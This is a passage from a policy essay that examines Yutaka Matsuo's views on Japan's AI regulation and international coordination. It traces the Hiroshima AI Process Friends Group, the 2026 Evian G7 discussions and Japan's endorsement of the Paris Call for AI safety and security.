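If parliament adopts the plan, Japan will come much closer to the middle position Matsuo gave it in 2024. It would have more binding law on advanced AI than it has now, but that law would cover less than the EU's and would include an intermediate step between a failure to comply and a penalty. Japan would be partly following others, since the group also wants its rules to fit with those abroad and cited the duties in EU and Californian law among its reasons to act.

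The plan also follows from the study group's own test, that the state should regulate where it cannot expect voluntary effort. Companies that ignore the state's questions give it a reason to regulate. The report that Matsuo oversaw deserves some credit for this. But the plan corrects the optimism of December 2024, because the Act's power to gather information, which he had singled out as a strength, is the part that the working group found inadequate.

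Companies disagree about how far the rules should go. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases of serious actual harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language-model company, wanted the state to request only the information it needs, and warned that rules that did not cover foreign services would burden domestic firms unfairly. Matsuo's seat on SoftBank's board ties him to one of the companies lobbying over the plan.

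Matsuo is not one of the working group's seven members. 日本時事新聞 reported in *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) that an October list put him in a different group, which is choosing indicators for the government's AI Basic Plan. But both groups sit under the AI strategy expert panel, which Matsuo was chairing in April 2026. According to the minutes of the panel's meeting on 9 April, the law professor Naoto Ikegai warned that the Act relied on voluntary information-gathering and that the government needed to make its guidance more effective. Matsuo wanted the national strategy to define Japan's relations with the United States, middle powers and the Global South, and to organise policy tools such as laws, guidelines, certification and subsidies. He did not say which new laws he would support, and he no longer sorted countries by how strictly they regulate.

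Ikegai, Tonomura and the lawyer Okada are now in the working group. All three helped write the February 2024 draft that described the major powers as moving towards binding rules for advanced models, and they all served on panels that Matsuo chaired.

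## Matsuo on international coordination

Matsuo has often presented Japan as a leader in international talks on AI. He has said much less about what those talks should produce. A person who favours "coordination" between countries could want any of three things:

- **Shared principles.** Governments endorse the same broad aims, and each decides how to pursue them at home. The guiding principles work this way.
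- **Compatible rules.** National laws still differ, but governments agree on matters such as whose law applies, what counts as an incident and which tests to accept. This is the interoperability that the council called for in May 2023.
- **Binding commitments.** Governments accept duties to one another, for example in a treaty, and perhaps let an international agency check that they comply.

Binding commitments cost a government far more freedom than shared principles do, so support for principles does not imply support for a treaty.

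### Matsuo's remarks from 2023 to 2025

In a slide for the AI Strategy Council's meeting of 26 May 2023, Matsuo proposed that Japan discuss its approach to generative AI's risks at home, and added that presenting the approach abroad was also important. Japan would start from its existing principles for human-centred AI, work out which problems current law could handle, and prepare to respond quickly to unknown risks. His word for presenting the approach, 発信, means sending out a message, which Japan can do without other countries' agreement, so the remark shows, at most, support for shared principles. Japan had little time to settle its approach at home first, because the G7 working group met four days after the council.

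On the same slide, Matsuo briefly mentioned Data Free Flow with Trust, a Japanese proposal for moving data across borders under rules that people can trust. The proposal involves compatible rules, but he brought it up only as part of preparing data for models in fields such as medicine and finance.

His language was more ambitious in a slide deck of December 2023, *生成AIの進展と活用可能性* ("Progress and potential uses of generative AI"). He wrote that the council was holding discussions with a view to a leading role in building international rules, and that people expected Japan to draw up the world's standard rules. Standard rules would go well beyond shared principles. However, he did not say who expected this, and the slide cites an article on a website of the internet provider So-net. It also notes that the G7 ministers had avoided specific rules in April 2023 because their countries saw the new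 technology so differently. (On the same slide Japan appears beside the United States, as a country that does without new laws, and not between the United States and the EU.)

Another slide in the deck, labelled as Matsuo's personal view of Japan's prospects, has only one international item, the business aim of expanding from Asia to the rest of the world. The ambition to write the world's rules therefore looks more like his description of what others hoped for than his own proposal.

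Matsuo said in *KIZUNA* in early 2024 that it would be important for Japan to show leadership while continuing to balance international discussions on AI. According to a photo caption, he also thinks discussions on an international framework will become increasingly important as AI improves. He was discussing the G7's voluntary framework, so these remarks support shared principles. Balancing discussions could also mean working towards compatible rules or a treaty, but he mentioned neither.

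The caption does not explain why better AI makes the discussions more important. The obvious reason is that a more capable model can do more harm outside the country that built it. If so, principles that a government is free to ignore give its neighbours little protection, which is a reason to prefer binding commitments. But treaties take years, and Matsuo wants speed. He has not explained how he would weigh speed against binding commitments.

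On 31 May 2024 Matsuo briefed journalists from eight countries, including China and Russia. According to the Foreign Press Center Japan's *Generative AI and Japanese Initiatives* (2024), the centre had invited him to discuss, among other things, what Japan needed to do to lead in developing international rules. In his slides, he listed the Hiroshima AI Process and a new GPAI centre in Tokyo among Japan's good moves that year, under the category of leadership in global discussions. The slides include no proposal for a next step on rules. The international item among his ideas for future strategy is to join a plan for a Southeast Asian language model, which he listed under expansion into Asian markets.

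By April 2025, Matsuo's presentation no longer covered international rules. The closest thing in his slides was a demonstration of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes reports, with global AI risks as the sample topic.

China appears in those slides as a maker of impressive technology, with a humanoid robot on sale for $13,700 and DeepSeek-R1, an open model that Matsuo rated as equal to OpenAI's o1. In the two earlier decks, he had listed China among the 29 countries and regions that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the AI safety statement from the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit. The Hiroshima approach is hard to apply to China because a code agreed within the G7 has little influence on Chinese developers, and anyone can download an open model. Matsuo has made no known public comment on whether coordination should include China, on a treaty or an international AI agency, or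 on the international meetings of 2026.

### The server in Singapore

Matsuo came closest to a concrete cross-border problem at the Japan Economic Foundation's roundtable in April 2024. Other participants were debating what happens when a company trains AI on a cloud server in Singapore, and some argued that Singapore's copyright law would apply. If they were right, every company that uses the cloud might be subject to the laws of the countries where its provider's servers are located.

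Suppose a firm in Tokyo copies a large collection of Japanese text to that server and trains a model on it. The copying takes place in Singapore, but the firm and most of the authors are in Japan, so a lawyer could argue that either country's law applies. This matters if only one country allows the copying, because the project's legality could then depend on where the provider put the server.

Matsuo thought there was "almost no actual risk" of this happening. He worried that the employee in charge would find it harder to go ahead after hearing from a lawyer that a claim was possible. His other example was a language model trained on personal information. Legal experts could say only that the model itself might count as personal information, and so "nothing can be done". That problem doesn't involve a border, which suggests that he was talking about legal uncertainty inside Japanese companies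 rather than a lack of international agreement. The moderator, Toyoda, had asked him which policies startups needed.

His remedy was also domestic. He wanted the Japanese government to see that precedents and comments from legal experts existed, so that the people in charge would not have to take responsibility themselves. Toyoda drew an international lesson, suggesting that countries might do well to share how they sort out risks that cross borders. Matsuo did not take up the suggestion. Asked next for closing key words, he said that the current state of AI policy was very good.

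Still, Toyoda had a point. Japanese precedents would work well for the question about personal information, because Japanese authorities interpret Japanese law. They would help less with the question about the server, because a court in Singapore could rule differently from what a Japanese expert predicts, although the prediction may be enough to reassure a manager. Shared principles would not resolve this either, since the code of conduct includes a request that developers protect intellectual property but does not specify which country's law applies.

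The two governments could settle this with compatible rules, for instance by agreeing that the law of the developer's home country governs training. Such an agreement would have little effect unless courts in both countries had to follow it, so even this narrow problem needs a binding commitment.

Whether it's worth the trouble depends on Matsuo's estimate of the risk. If he was right, governments would spend years removing a danger that hardly exists, while a few published opinions could get projects moving within months. Akiko Murakami, who headed Japan's AI Safety Institute, suggested another measure that needs no foreign consent. Companies would tell the government what they had learned about other countries' rules, and the government would share it with everyone.

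### The Friends Group

Kishida announced the Friends Group at the OECD in May 2024. In the speech, published in the Government of Japan's *co creation of the flow of change* (2024), he invited countries to work together on AI's opportunities and risks. In *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says joining is voluntary.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, and Matsuo gave a keynote speech on the opening day. Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions took part, according to *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025), by NICT, a Japanese state research institute. The official reports mention Matsuo's speech but don't describe what he said, so it isn't evidence of his views, including what he wanted from countries outside the G7.

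On the second day the members presented their own AI policies. The meeting was also meant as training for developing countries, according to the ministry's March 2025 report. Sixteen companies and organisations formed a Partners' Community to support the group and bring more firms into the reporting framework. Its members included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SoftBank Corp. and the World Bank.

The members met in Tokyo again in March 2026. In a message to that meeting, Takaichi, by then prime minister, described AI as a cornerstone of Japan's growth strategy (Takaichi, 2026, *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). By July, about 70 countries and regions belonged to the group, according to Japan's statement at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

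The group's growth is the best evidence that Japan has exercised the leadership Matsuo called for. It shows that many governments want to be associated with the shared principles, but not that their rules have become more compatible, since a country can join without changing any law. The code's list of actions has not changed as the group has grown.

Much of what Japan now offers its partners is cooperation on developing and using AI, rather than rules. In the July statement, Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, spoke of developing AI that reflects each country's language and culture, training people, working on social problems together and ensuring AI safety. The focus on language is close to Matsuo's interest in a Southeast Asian language model, though there is no sign that the policy came from him.

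### Evian and Paris in 2026

At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, leaders discussed AI over a working lunch with the heads of twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), Takaichi credited Japan with leading international discussions through the Hiroshima AI Process, spoke of serious risks from the most advanced AI, and called for better cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity. The summary includes no commitment by Japan to a new international rule.

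Takaichi went further on 9 November, when she joined a meeting hosted by France online. She warned of cyberattacks and of losing control of AI, and argued that international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). Matsuo's 2024 caption did not give this reason.

Japan signed the resulting declaration, although reports conflict. On the German-language news site Sumikai, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Takaichi had not signed. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also omits Japan, but according to that page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and the statement was being updated.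 The Dutch government's list of 10 November, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes Japan, along with the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, which are also missing from the Canadian list. Ziegler probably relied on an early list.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's version of the text, names the Hiroshima AI Process first among the efforts the signatories are building on. Most of their additions concern compatible rules. Governments, researchers and developers are to establish a common framework, with common technical standards, for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository. They also see value in classifying incidents the same way. Matsuo did not ask for any of this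 in his known remarks, but it fits his wish for texts as specific as consensus allows.

The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but each country's own authorities set or recognise those standards, so a government with few standards has promised little. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training. On serious incidents, the signatories only see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The commitment to comply with safety standards would mean more for Japan if parliament adopted the planned revision of the AI Act, which would create legal duties.

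The list of signatories is also short. Government.nl names nine countries, and only four (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) belong to the G7. The United States and China are absent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Google and Meta did not, although both had sent someone to the lunch in Evian. The Hiroshima texts are less demanding, but all seven G7 governments endorsed them.

Takaichi also repeated at the November meeting that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. As host, Japan would regain some of the influence over the agenda that it had as G7 chair in 2023. It would also have to choose between a text that many countries can sign and a more demanding one that fewer would sign. Matsuo's remarks about leadership and balance are of little help in making that choice.
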